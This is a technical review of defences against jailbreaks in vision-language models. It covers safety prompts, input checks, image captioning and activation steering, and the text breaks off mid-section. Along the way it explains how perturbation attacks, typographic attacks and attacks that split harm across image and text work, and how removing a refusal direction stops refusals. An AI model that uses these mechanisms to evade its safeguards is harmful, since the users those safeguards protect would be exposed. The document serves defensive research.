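# Representation-level and prompt-level defences against jailbreaks in vision-language models

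## How images and text reach the model, and where a defence can act

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can upload a photograph and ask a question about it, and the model answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway. Because a VLM takes both kinds of input, an attacker can put the jailbreak in the text, the image or both.

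A prompt-level defence against jailbreaks adds to, screens or rewrites the input without intervening in the model's internal computation. A representation-level defence reads or changes the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each piece of the input while producing an answer.

### From photograph to answer

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) pair a photograph of a spoiled dish with a question about how to serve it, because the danger comes from the combination. The same question about fresh food is harmless, and so is a request to describe the spoiled dish.

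The photograph goes first to a vision encoder, a neural network that divides the picture into square patches and computes a vector of features for each. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 vectors. The language model cannot use these yet, because it expects vectors of the kind it learned for words. A smaller component, the projector, does the conversion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix for this in LLaVA, an early open VLM:

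$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $H_v$ contains the resulting image tokens, which have the same number of dimensions as the model's word vectors. The language model receives the image tokens and the question's tokens in one sequence. Attackers exploit the fact that an image token need not match any word in the vocabulary.

Recent models keep this three-part design but make it slightly more complex. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models whose projector is a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. The models also add features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the activations in the first three layers of the language model.

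Inside the language model the sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer $\ell$ takes the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ of token $i$ and adds to it twice:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{1:i}^{\ell}), \qquad h_i^{\ell+1} = \tilde{h}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i)$$

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The second term is a further computation on that token alone. Because each layer adds its output to its input, a vector that a defender inserts at one layer carries into later layers.

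Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the image comes first in the sequence, its tokens cannot draw on the question. Zhang and colleagues changed the question while keeping the image fixed and found that the activations at the image tokens did not change at any layer of the two models they tested. A safety check that reads only those tokens therefore cannot tell whether the user wants to act on a harmful image or have it described. The last token of the prompt is the first position where activations can reflect both the image and the whole question, which is why so many representation-level defences work there.

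The model uses the last token's activation in the final layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The scores for the first token determine how likely the model is to start a refusal or a harmful answer.

### Where the refusals come from

Developers have usually built VLMs by attaching an encoder and a projector to an existing language model. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues started from Vicuna, a text-only chatbot. They first trained the projector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. None of those three categories was designed to teach refusal, so LLaVA presumably learned to refuse mostly from the language model's earlier text training.

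D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe this inheritance as typical because harmful examples that combine images and text are much harder to collect than harmful text. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that visual training without safety data weakens the inherited refusals, and weakens them further when it updates more of the model's parameters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, cite a direct comparison by Pantazopoulos and colleagues, who found three VLMs easier to jailbreak than their underlying language models.

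This account does not fit every model. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen's developers trained the later Qwen3.5 models natively on interleaved text, images and video, so "inherited" does not describe those models' refusals well. Harmful text can also get past refusals more often than harmful images. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, harmful requests succeeded 47.18% of the time on average when the text carried the harm and 32.25% when the image did. The paper's explanation is that explicit written instructions still influence these models more than visual cues do. The mix of languages may also matter, since refusals learned mainly in English could be weaker in other languages.

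### Families of attack

A perturbation attack makes small changes to an image's pixels. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a harmful answer and shift many of them slightly, often too little for a person to notice. This method suits images better than text because pixel values vary almost continuously, while words are discrete. Ye and colleagues regard that continuous, high-dimensional space as a weak link that is very hard to defend. An attacker without the weights can compute the changes on a similar model, or on a public vision encoder that many VLMs share, and hope that the image also works on the target.

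A typographic attack writes the harmful request into the image and pairs it with an innocuous typed prompt. FigStep is the standard benchmark for such attacks. They work because the model can read and follow text in images, and may do so, in the words of *UniSAFE* (2026), "with less scrutiny than a direct textual input". A filter that inspects only the typed prompt misses the harmful request.

A VLM is exposed to older, text-only attacks because it contains a language model. Any accompanying image may be irrelevant to these attacks. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that use the model's internals, for example to optimise a string of characters that follows the request, from attacks that need only the ability to send prompts. The second group includes requests inside fictional scenarios, translations into unusual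 languages or codes, and prompts that another language model generates.

The remaining family is requests that are harmful only when image and text are combined. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) gives the example of a photo looking down from a rooftop, paired with text about exploring new worlds. The user may be suicidal, and an encouraging reply could do terrible harm. Human raters judged 53.29% of GPT-4V's answers to such cases safe, and 13 of the 15 models tested scored below 50%. Those models are long out of date, but such requests are still hard to defend against because the image and the text each look safe when checked separately.

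The rooftop case is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, because the person is not attacking anything. But an attacker can use the same structure on purpose by putting one part of a harmful instruction in the image and the rest in the text. HoliSafe, a benchmark that *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses for both training and testing, labels each case with three letters for the safety of the image, the text and the two together. USU is an unsafe image with a safe question, which are unsafe together. SSU is the rooftop case, where the image and text are each safe but their combination is unsafe.

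### Before, inside and after the model

A defence can act before, inside or after the model. Before the model, an input filter decides whether to let an input through, and a safety prompt, such as AdaShield's, adds an instruction to check for harm and refuse. Other prompt-level methods rewrite the question or clean noise from the image. Inside the model, a defence such as ASTRA changes the activations during generation. After the model, a checker examines the finished answer. ECSO, one of the output methods in Ye and colleagues' survey, has the VLM assess its own response. If the response looks harmful, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the VLM answer again from text alone.

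Some methods do not fit neatly into one of these categories. CoCA measures how a safety instruction shifts the model's scores for the next token, then applies that shift directly to the scores. Ye and colleagues classify it as an internal defence, although it changes the output scores and not the activations. Terms also vary. Yi and colleagues contrast prompt-level defences with "model-level" ones, a category broader than reading or changing activations because it includes fine-tuning on safety examples.

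The two levels also require different access. Anyone who can send text to a model can add a safety prompt, even through a commercial interface. All five internal methods in Ye and colleagues' table require white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and computations. A company that rents a model usually doesn't have this access.

A defender with access still has to know what to look for among thousands of numbers per token. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a surprisingly simple answer in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their recipe is a difference in means. In the form that D'Incà and colleagues use, it reads:

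$$d^{\ell} = \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\ell} - \mu_{\mathrm{acc}}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{\ell}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{\ell}(x)$$

$R$ is a set of harmful requests that the model refused, $A$ is a set of harmless requests that it accepted, and $h^{\ell}(x)$ is the last-token activation for request $x$ at layer $\ell$. The refusal direction, $d^{\ell}$, is the mean of $h^{\ell}(x)$ over $R$ minus its mean over $A$. Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual requests, and subtracting keeps the difference between the two groups. When Arditi and colleagues erased this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

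Dividing $d^{\ell}$ by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{d}^{\ell}$. The dot product of an activation with $\hat{d}^{\ell}$ measures how far the activation points towards refusal. A defence can treat this value as a warning, or raise it by adding a positive multiple of $\hat{d}^{\ell}$ to the activation. A vector added to activations in this way is called a steering vector.

Representing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear questions. But steering along any of the 11 produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A defender who only wants more refusals therefore loses less by using a single direction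 than one might expect from the differences between them.

### What the measures count and what they miss

Most experiments report the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that yield a harmful response. The result depends heavily on how the judge decides which responses are harmful. Chen and colleagues warn that evaluators often count answers that sound compliant but contain nothing usable, such as invented instructions, which inflates the rate. ASR also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a model that refuses every request gets the best possible score, zero.

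The toxicity score is the average rating that a classifier, such as Perspective API or Detoxify, gives to a set of generated texts. These classifiers are designed to detect abuse, identity attacks and similar language, so they suit tests of hateful output. They are much less suited to tests of dangerous information, because calmly worded instructions for making a poison contain no insults and can score low.

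Researchers often measure the refusal rate by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I am sorry". The method needs little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals in unusual wording and counts an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal. An answer without a stock phrase may also be gibberish rather than compliance. This problem matters more for representation-level defences than for most others, because strong steering can damage a model's fluency.

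Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test cases. *SafeRI* (2026) describes XSTest as containing 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *VSCBench* (2025) extends the idea to images, for instance by pairing the same question with pictures of poisonous and harmless mushrooms. Utility scores, which measure how well a model does ordinary tasks, are a weak substitute because those tasks contain few borderline requests. A defence can make a model refuse a nurse's question about overdoses without lowering its utility score.

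Five benchmarks recur in this literature. The first three in the table test safety, the other two utility.

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 image-and-text items across 13 safety scenarios |
| AdvBench | About 500 harmful requests in text |
| RealToxicityPrompts | About 100,000 sentence openings from web text, which a model has to continue |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended questions about images that draw on six abilities, including recognition, reading and mathematics, in 16 combinations |
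| MME | Yes-or-no questions about images, in 14 tasks of perception and cognition |

A subtler defect of benchmarks for combined harm is that a classifier can predict the label from the image or the text alone. Zhang and colleagues audited five public safety benchmarks and found that the image alone helped predict the label in all five. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two of the benchmarks, classifiers that had no access to the question reached 0.876 to 0.899 on new images. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.914 on HoliSafe from the request alone. A defence that does well on such a test may only be detecting suspicious pictures or suspicious words.

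To prevent classifiers from relying on the image or the text alone, Zhang and colleagues crossed safe and hazardous scenes with requests to observe and requests to act, so that only one of the four combinations was unsafe. A rule based on one input can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of these groups of four. Simple linear classifiers on the intermediate activations of Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 95.8% of them. This is encouraging for representation-level defences, because the activations contain the information they need. It is less clear whether the model itself combines scene and intention, since a classifier given separately encoded image and text reached 93.0%. When the researchers tested trained classifiers on a different benchmark, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

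## Safety prompts, input checks and rewriting

"Prompt filter" is a loose name for safety prompts, input filters and rewriting. An input filter can block a request before the model answers it, whereas a safety prompt relies on the model under attack to refuse.

### Adding an instruction

The simplest safety prompt is the self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed for ChatGPT in 2023. The developer uses a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's request, to tell the assistant to behave responsibly.

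Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, adapted the idea to VLMs. They aimed it at typographic attacks and at images generated from harmful keywords. Their test attacks were FigStep and QR, the attack behind MM-SafetyBench, which pairs an innocuous question with an image that carries the harmful content. The static version, AdaShield-S, puts one fixed text $P_s$ in front of every query. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) writes this as

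$$\hat{Q} = P_s \oplus Q$$

where $Q$ is the user's text and $\oplus$ joins the two. The image goes in unchanged. $P_s$ directs the model to look for harmful text or objects in the image, then to consider image and request together. If it finds harm it should answer "I am sorry", and otherwise it should carry out the request.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this prompt with parts removed. Without the prescribed apology, the ASR of QR on LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 24.43% to 64.61%. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because they measured ASR by searching for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", and the full prompt tells the model to use one. Without the closing instruction to carry out safe requests, the MM-Vet score of another model, CogVLM, fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

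The prompt's exact wording has a large effect, which differs between models. On LLaVA, a shorter prompt that covered only the image inspection cut FigStep's attack success rate to 0.23%, compared with 26.05% for the full prompt. On CogVLM, the rate was 24.42% with the shorter prompt and zero with the full one.

The static prompt did poorly on subjects such as law, finance and health, where the line between harmful and harmless depends on the subject. The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, therefore builds a pool of specialised prompts:

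1. The developer sends the target VLM a harmful query with the current safety prompt and searches the answer for refusal phrases.
2. If the model complied, a second language model, the "defender", receives the failed prompt and the harmful answer. It writes a new prompt and gives a reason for the change.
3. The two models repeat this exchange until the target refuses.
4. The developer tries the successful prompt on a small validation set, discards it if it works only for the original query, and rewords the survivors for variety.
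5. Each remaining prompt goes into the pool, filed under the harmful query that produced it.

When a new query arrives, CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and text to comparable vectors, turns its text and image into vectors. AdaShield-A joins them into one vector $z_t$ and looks for the most similar stored query:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i \cos(z_t, z_i)$$

It adds prompt $P_{i^*}$ only if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Below the threshold it treats the query as harmless and adds nothing.

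These results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old. Each cell gives the figure with no defence, then with the static prompt, then with the adaptive prompt.

| Model | QR, ASR (%) | FigStep, ASR (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.75 / 24.43 / 15.22 | 70.47 / 26.05 / 10.47 | 36.8 / 35.2 / 36.3 |
| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | 83.62 / 16.07 / 1.37 | 85.19 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 50.0 / 45.9 / 51.0 |
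| MiniGPT-v2-13B | 65.75 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 95.71 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 14.8 / 1.4 / 13.9 |

Despite the zeros for MiniGPT-v2, the last column shows that the static prompt made the model almost useless. The adaptive version restored most of its score, presumably because ordinary questions fell below $\beta$ and reached the model without a safety prompt.

The rule adds a safety prompt only when a query's similarity to harmful queries the developer has already collected passes a threshold, so a new kind of attack that resembles none of them gets no safety prompt.

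The specialised prompts also work less well on models they weren't built for. When Wang, Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA the pool built for CogVLM, QR's ASR was 22.26%, close to the 24.43% of the static prompt. CogVLM kept more than half of the improvement when it used LLaVA's pool. Choosing a prompt at random from LLaVA's own pool gave LLaVA an ASR of 18.20%, only three points worse than choosing by similarity.

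Some of the refined prompts are also crude. One tells the model to begin any answer to a financial question with "I am sorry" and to offer no suggestions. A user who asks what an index fund is would get a refusal if the question resembled the stored query, and such refusals would barely affect the MM-Vet score.

AdaShield performed better in later tests than these details might suggest. In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison across six models, its static prompt reduced the average ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 22.2% to 3.5%, and its adaptive prompt reduced it to 2.0%.

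*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task and a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Each dialogue has three user turns about one image. In an "escalation" dialogue, the user starts innocently and gradually reveals a harmful aim. In a "context-switch" dialogue, the user first asks a harmful question, such as which part of a cliff is best for pushing someone off, then asks questions that would be harmless on their own. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. AdaShield-A raised the score for handling unsafe dialogues from 2.42 to 3.49 in escalation and from 2.87 to 3.89 in context-switch, while helpfulness in safe dialogues fell by at most 0.1.

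The same experiment gives reason to doubt that the model understood the danger better. Liu, Kim and colleagues also had it pick the user's real intention from four descriptions. On unsafe context-switch dialogues, its accuracy fell from 76.20% to 51.30% with AdaShield-A. They interpret this as the model answering more conservatively without recognising intent better. The safety prompt may also have made the model less likely to select a description of something harmful, in which case the multiple-choice test understates what it recognised.

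### Checking the input

A basic input filter runs a classifier over the typed prompt and blocks toxic content. Another blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks produce. Neither filter is much use against a typographic attack, where the typed prompt may ask only for the steps of an activity named at the bottom of the image.

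*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks a text or image input by making several altered copies and comparing the model's answers to them. Of its 18 alteration methods, 16 make random changes and the other two choose changes based on the content. If the answers differ in meaning by more than a threshold, JailGuard flags the original input as an attack.

JailGuard relies on jailbreaks being fragile. A perturbation attack depends on precise pixel values, so the model may comply with one altered copy and refuse another, while its answers to a harmless question should stay much the same. JailGuard should therefore have more trouble with sturdier attacks. If a request written in large letters stays legible in every copy and the model complies each time, the answers will agree and the input will look harmless. The check also takes more computation, because the model has to answer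 several copies of every query, including the harmless ones.

### Replacing the image with words

Rewriting defences start from the observation that a VLM often refuses a text request that it would fulfil with an image attached. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* using VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests paired with benign images that aren't needed to answer them. Four of the five models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the image, but all five came close to 100% without it.

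The models were much better at judging answers than at withholding them. LLaVA-1.5-7B classified over 95% of a set of 1,000 answers correctly as safe or unsafe, whether or not it could see the image. Gou and colleagues built their defence, ECSO, on these two findings:

1. The VLM answers the query as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If so, the VLM writes a caption of the image, with the user's question in view so that the caption covers what the question needs.
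4. The VLM answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average share of harmless answers across eight scenarios from 48.8% to 86.4% on MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with written text. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its scenario scores and stated gain of 37.6 points both imply 48.8%.) For all five models, the self-check raised a false alarm on fewer than 5% of the harmless questions in each benchmark.

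Removing the image seems to make answers safer. When Gou and colleagues kept it alongside the caption, the share of harmless answers on VLSafe fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The added instruction also helps, so ECSO is partly a safety prompt. ECSO scored higher on MM-SafetyBench than the same model did on text-only versions of the questions, which Gou and colleagues attribute to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" in the instruction.

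A caption can also lose information. In one of their examples, a generic caption of two elephants left out their positions, and the model then answered a question about those positions incorrectly. A caption can omit signs of danger in the same way. If the caption of a spoiled dish says only "a plate of food", a question about how to serve it looks harmless, and nothing in the text would prompt the language model to refuse. ECSO would fail even earlier if the self-check missed the danger in the first answer, because it would then not generate a caption at all.

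*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) tries to lose less of the image's content by describing it in several ways. One component marks high- and low-activation regions on a heat map, another cuts the foreground out from the background, and a third extracts any written text. GPT-4o, a separate and much stronger VLM, then describes the first two results. All of this goes into a prompt that tells the target model to act as a security auditor and to refuse the request if it could lead to harmful content, but otherwise carry it out.

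DefenSee also changes the rule for skipping the defence. It compares each input $x$ with a small set of known harmful queries and a small set of known harmless ones, using vectors $\phi$ from an encoder such as CLIP, and runs the full procedure if either condition holds:

$$\max_{m \in \mathrm{harmful}} \mathrm{sim}(\phi(x), \phi(m)) > 0.72 \quad \text{or} \quad 1 - \max_{b \in \mathrm{harmless}} \mathrm{sim}(\phi(x), \phi(b)) > 0.16$$

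The second condition closes the gap in AdaShield-A by triggering the defence when an input doesn't resemble anything in either set. An unfamiliar attack can then get past only if it resembles an ordinary question.

On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee's attack success rate averaged 1.40% over three types of MM-SafetyBench image, compared with 8.11% for AdaShield-A and about 47% without a defence. DefenSee also refused 12.16% of the questions in MM-Vet, which are all harmless, while AdaShield-A refused 13.07%. Refusing roughly one in eight harmless questions is a lot for a product that people use to ask about their photographs.

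It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the elaborate image analysis. Leaving out any one of the three components raised the ASR from 1.79% to at most 2.26%, in a test that counted refusal phrases. GPT-4o's descriptions and the auditor prompt may account for most of the improvement. Wang, Fok and Thing could have tested this by giving the auditor prompt a single plain GPT-4o caption, but their ablation did not include this condition. They left perturbation attacks and multi-turn conversations to future work.

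Wang, Fok and Thing report an ASR of 43.04% for ECSO on MiniGPT-4, barely below that of the undefended model. Gou and colleagues had tested ECSO on other models and on only eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, because even text-only models did poorly on the rest. Wang, Fok and Thing also scored answers differently, averaging a language model's verdict with a search for listed refusal phrases, which might miss an ECSO answer such as "It is not ethical to provide advice". But ECSO is also limited by the target model's own judgement, as Gou and colleagues acknowledge, and MiniGPT-4's may be poor.

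### Refusing more, or telling harm apart better

All these methods make models refuse more harmful inputs. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do so by making the model refuse all kinds of requests more often ("safety shift") or by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly ("harmfulness discrimination"). It evaluates 28 defences, including combinations.

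For each query $x$ they had the model choose between complying and refusing, and recorded the probability $p(x)$ of the refusal option. They did this twice with the options swapped and took the average. For a defence $\delta$, the first measure is the change in the mean:

$$\text{Mean shift} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}[p_{\delta}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}[p(x)]$$

They computed it once with $D$ as the harmful queries and once with $D$ as the harmless ones. The second measure compares the two distributions of refusal probabilities:

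$$\text{Distance change} = \mathrm{Dist}(P^{\delta}_{\mathrm{harmless}}, P^{\delta}_{\mathrm{harmful}}) - \mathrm{Dist}(P_{\mathrm{harmless}}, P_{\mathrm{harmful}})$$

Dist can be any measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a defence raises the average refusal probability from 0.3 to 0.6 for harmful queries and from 0.1 to 0.4 for harmless ones. The mean shift is 0.3 in both groups, so the averages are still 0.2 apart.

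Safety prompts and safety fine-tuning mostly produced a shift. Rewriting the query, by captioning the image or having the model first state the user's intention, moved the two groups apart. Random noise, such as masking part of the image or swapping words, had little of either effect. Long and colleagues found the same two effects in three other VLMs and in a text-only model.

The paper's subtitle, "A Mechanistic Investigation", slightly overstates the method, which relies on the model's stated choices about what it would do and doesn't examine activations. Across defences, the rank correlation between these stated choices and refusals in real answers was 0.59, so the real answers are better evidence. The table shows the real answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests answered. MOSSBench's harmless requests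 look alarming.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 98 | 14 / 97 |
| AdaShield-style static prompt | 12 / 96 | 32 / 96 |
| Prompt with example refusals and answers | 15 / 97 | 37 / 95 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20 / 95 | 50 / 88 |
| Caption added, image kept | 9 / 98 | 21 / 98 |
| Caption only, image removed | 16 / 95 | 34 / 94 |
| Example prompt + fine-tuning | 60 / 90 | 65 / 77 |
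| Stated intention + static prompt | 36 / 97 | 51 / 86 |
| Caption only + static prompt | 96 / 25 | 93 / 16 |

No single method did well. Combining two that both shift the model towards refusal, the example prompt and fine-tuning, gave 60% on MM-SafetyBench, far more than either alone, but the model then turned away almost a quarter of MOSSBench's harmless requests. Pairing a rewrite with a safety prompt cost less: adding the stated intention to the static prompt tripled refusals on MM-SafetyBench with no loss on harmless requests there. On MOSSBench it did have a cost, with answers to harmless requests falling from 96% to 86%. (Readers who look up the paper should know that it calls combinations of the same mechanism "inter-mechanism" and combinations of different ones "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what one would expect.)

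The setup in the last row is close to applying ECSO's final step to every query, and it makes the model refuse most harmless requests. ECSO avoids this by using that step only on answers the self-check has flagged. The effect also depends on the model. With the same combination, the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones on MM-SafetyBench.

The result for the static prompt is hard to reconcile with AdaShield's own. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Long and colleagues found that the prompt raised refusals from 10% to 18%, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues had reported that it cut QR's ASR from 75.75% to 24.43%. Long and colleagues put the text in the system prompt and added an opening line, while AdaShield places it directly before the query. The test samples may also have differed. Neither paper isolates the cause, but a defence whose effect varies this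 much with its set-up needs testing in the exact form a developer will use.

Safety prompts can fail partly because they are just more text in the sequence, and only the model's training gives them priority over the attacker's text and image. In a further test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a reduced version of the JailbreakV-28K benchmark, the static prompt raised refusals of persuasive written jailbreaks from 62% to 85% but lowered refusals of FigStep attacks from 9% to zero. An attacker who knows the safety prompt and has the model's weights can also optimise an image with that prompt already in place.

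### Access and a borderline case

A company that rents a VLM can use these defences because they need no access to the model's weights. It can build AdaShield's prompt pool by sending queries, or run ECSO by calling the model several times. Safety prompts also add little delay. Wang, Fok and Thing measured about 5.15 seconds per query without a defence, 5.27 with AdaShield-A, 6.68 with DefenSee and more than 15 with ECSO.

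SafetyReminder, a defence presented at the AI conference AAAI, is less convenient than a written safety prompt because it requires training. It uses a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that training adjusts directly and that need not correspond to any words. It inserts these vectors into the text the model is generating, so the reminder can arrive after an answer has begun, when the attack may already have overridden a safety prompt at the start of the input.

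These trained vectors are still a prompt, because they occupy positions in the sequence and the model's layers process them like ordinary tokens. But a developer needs the model's gradients to train them and access to its input vectors to insert them, so neither is possible through a text-only interface. The vectors influence later activations through attention, whereas a steering vector changes those activations directly.

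## Why acting on activations might generalise better

A new kind of attack can get past AdaShield-A because it resembles none of the stored queries. The case for representation-level defences is that an attack can look new at the input and still produce familiar activations. The argument has four premises:

1. Jailbreaks differ widely at the input.
2. Successful jailbreaks put the model into a shared internal state.
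3. A defender can identify that state from a few examples.
4. Changing the activations in that state changes the answer.

If all four premises hold, a defence built from a handful of known attacks should also stop attacks its developer has never seen. The premise that jailbreaks differ at the input is easy to accept, because a pixel perturbation, a request written into a picture and a persuasive paragraph have almost nothing in common on the surface. The other premises need evidence, which is stronger for some than for others.

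### What an image does to the activations

Much of the evidence comes from work on a narrower problem, which is that adding an image weakens refusals that work on text. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V, on the same harmful requests in several forms. On VLSafe, whose images aren't needed to answer the requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 61.53% of the time with the original image and 56.87% with a blank one. The rate was 5.52% with a caption in place of the image and 1.91% with the request alone. A blank image contains nothing to misread, so on this dataset the mere presence of an image seems to cause most of the rise in unsafe answers.

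They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the last token's activations in the top layer. Inputs with images and inputs without them formed separate clusters. Their explanation is that images push activations out of the region in which the language model learned to refuse. Their correction, CMRM, estimates this push with a meaningless image $I_0$, such as a blank one, and reverses it:

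$$\hat{h} = h(I,T) + \alpha\,[\,h(T) - h(I_0,T)\,]$$

Here $h(I,T)$ is the last-token activation for image $I$ and text $T$, $h(T)$ is the activation for the text alone, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, which CMRM makes in every layer. One version computes the bracketed difference for each request. Another needs less computation because it uses the main direction of the differences across a dataset. The first version cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the second cut it to 5.41%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68% to about 66%. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 pushed the activations too far and damaged the answers.

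These clusters separate inputs with images from inputs without them, which is not the same as separating jailbreaks from other inputs. A harmless photograph of a dog would presumably move the activations too. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) proposed ShiftDC in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* to isolate the part of this movement that affects safety.

Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, pairing each image-and-text input with a text-only version in which a caption replaced the image. Linear classifiers trained on the middle layers' activations distinguished safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for the text-only versions but only about 65% for the image-and-text inputs. Classifiers trained on the text-only versions and tested on the image-and-text inputs labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

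To measure the effect of the image, they computed a safety direction $s$ from text alone, by subtracting the mean activation of harmful requests from that of harmless ones. They compared it with the shift that the image causes:

$$m = h(I,T) - h(c,T)$$

For requests that succeeded in jailbreaking the model, the cosine similarity between the average shift and $s$ was above 0.7. For requests that failed, it was below 0.2. The successful images had moved the activations towards the harmless side. ShiftDC removes only that part of the movement:

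$$\hat{h} = h(I,T) - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{h} \cdot s = h(c,T) \cdot s$. ShiftDC therefore moves the input's activation to where its caption would have put it along the safety direction, and leaves the rest of the visual information alone. This preserves more of the visual information than ECSO does, but ShiftDC depends on the caption in the same way. If the caption omits the danger, the correction moves the activation to a position that already looks harmless.

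On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC reduced FigStep's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5% and left the MM-Vet score almost unchanged, at 30.4 compared with 30.5. On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a generated picture with writing, the rate fell less, from 70.5% to 43.6%. The model's rate for text versions of the same requests was 49.2%, so little further reduction could be expected from a method that aims to restore text-level safety. In the illegal-activity scenario, where the rate for text was 10.2%, ShiftDC reduced the rate from 78.3% to 7.2%.

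### Whether jailbreaks share a state

Zou and colleagues interpret their results as a failure of perception, in which the image makes a harmful request look safe to the model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They point out that the evidence rests mainly on rewritten prompts, such as "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" paired with a picture of hacking. A model given such a prompt might miss the harm because the picture is ambiguous, or answer because the wording has changed.

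Wei and colleagues therefore kept the text explicitly harmful. They collected last-token activations from LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B for 3,000 ordinary requests and 7,290 harmful ones, and divided the harmful ones by whether the model had refused. In LLaVA, the first principal component separated ordinary from harmful requests, and the second separated refused from answered ones. Linear classifiers separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a jailbroken model is in a distinct state in which it detects the harm but fails to refuse.

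The separation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The last token's final activation determines the scores for the first word of the answer, so refused and answered requests have to differ somewhere near the end of the network. The ordinary requests also came from an instruction-tuning dataset and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so the classifiers may have picked up differences of style. As further evidence that the model detects harm, Wei and colleagues note that many jailbroken answers contain safety warnings. But they searched for phrases including "it is essential to", which in their own sample answer introduces advice to cover one's tracks. (That answer does also end with a genuine warning.)

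Their better evidence comes from a single direction, $j$, which runs from the mean activation of refused harmful requests to that of answered ones, scaled to length 1. They measured how far the image moves a request along it:

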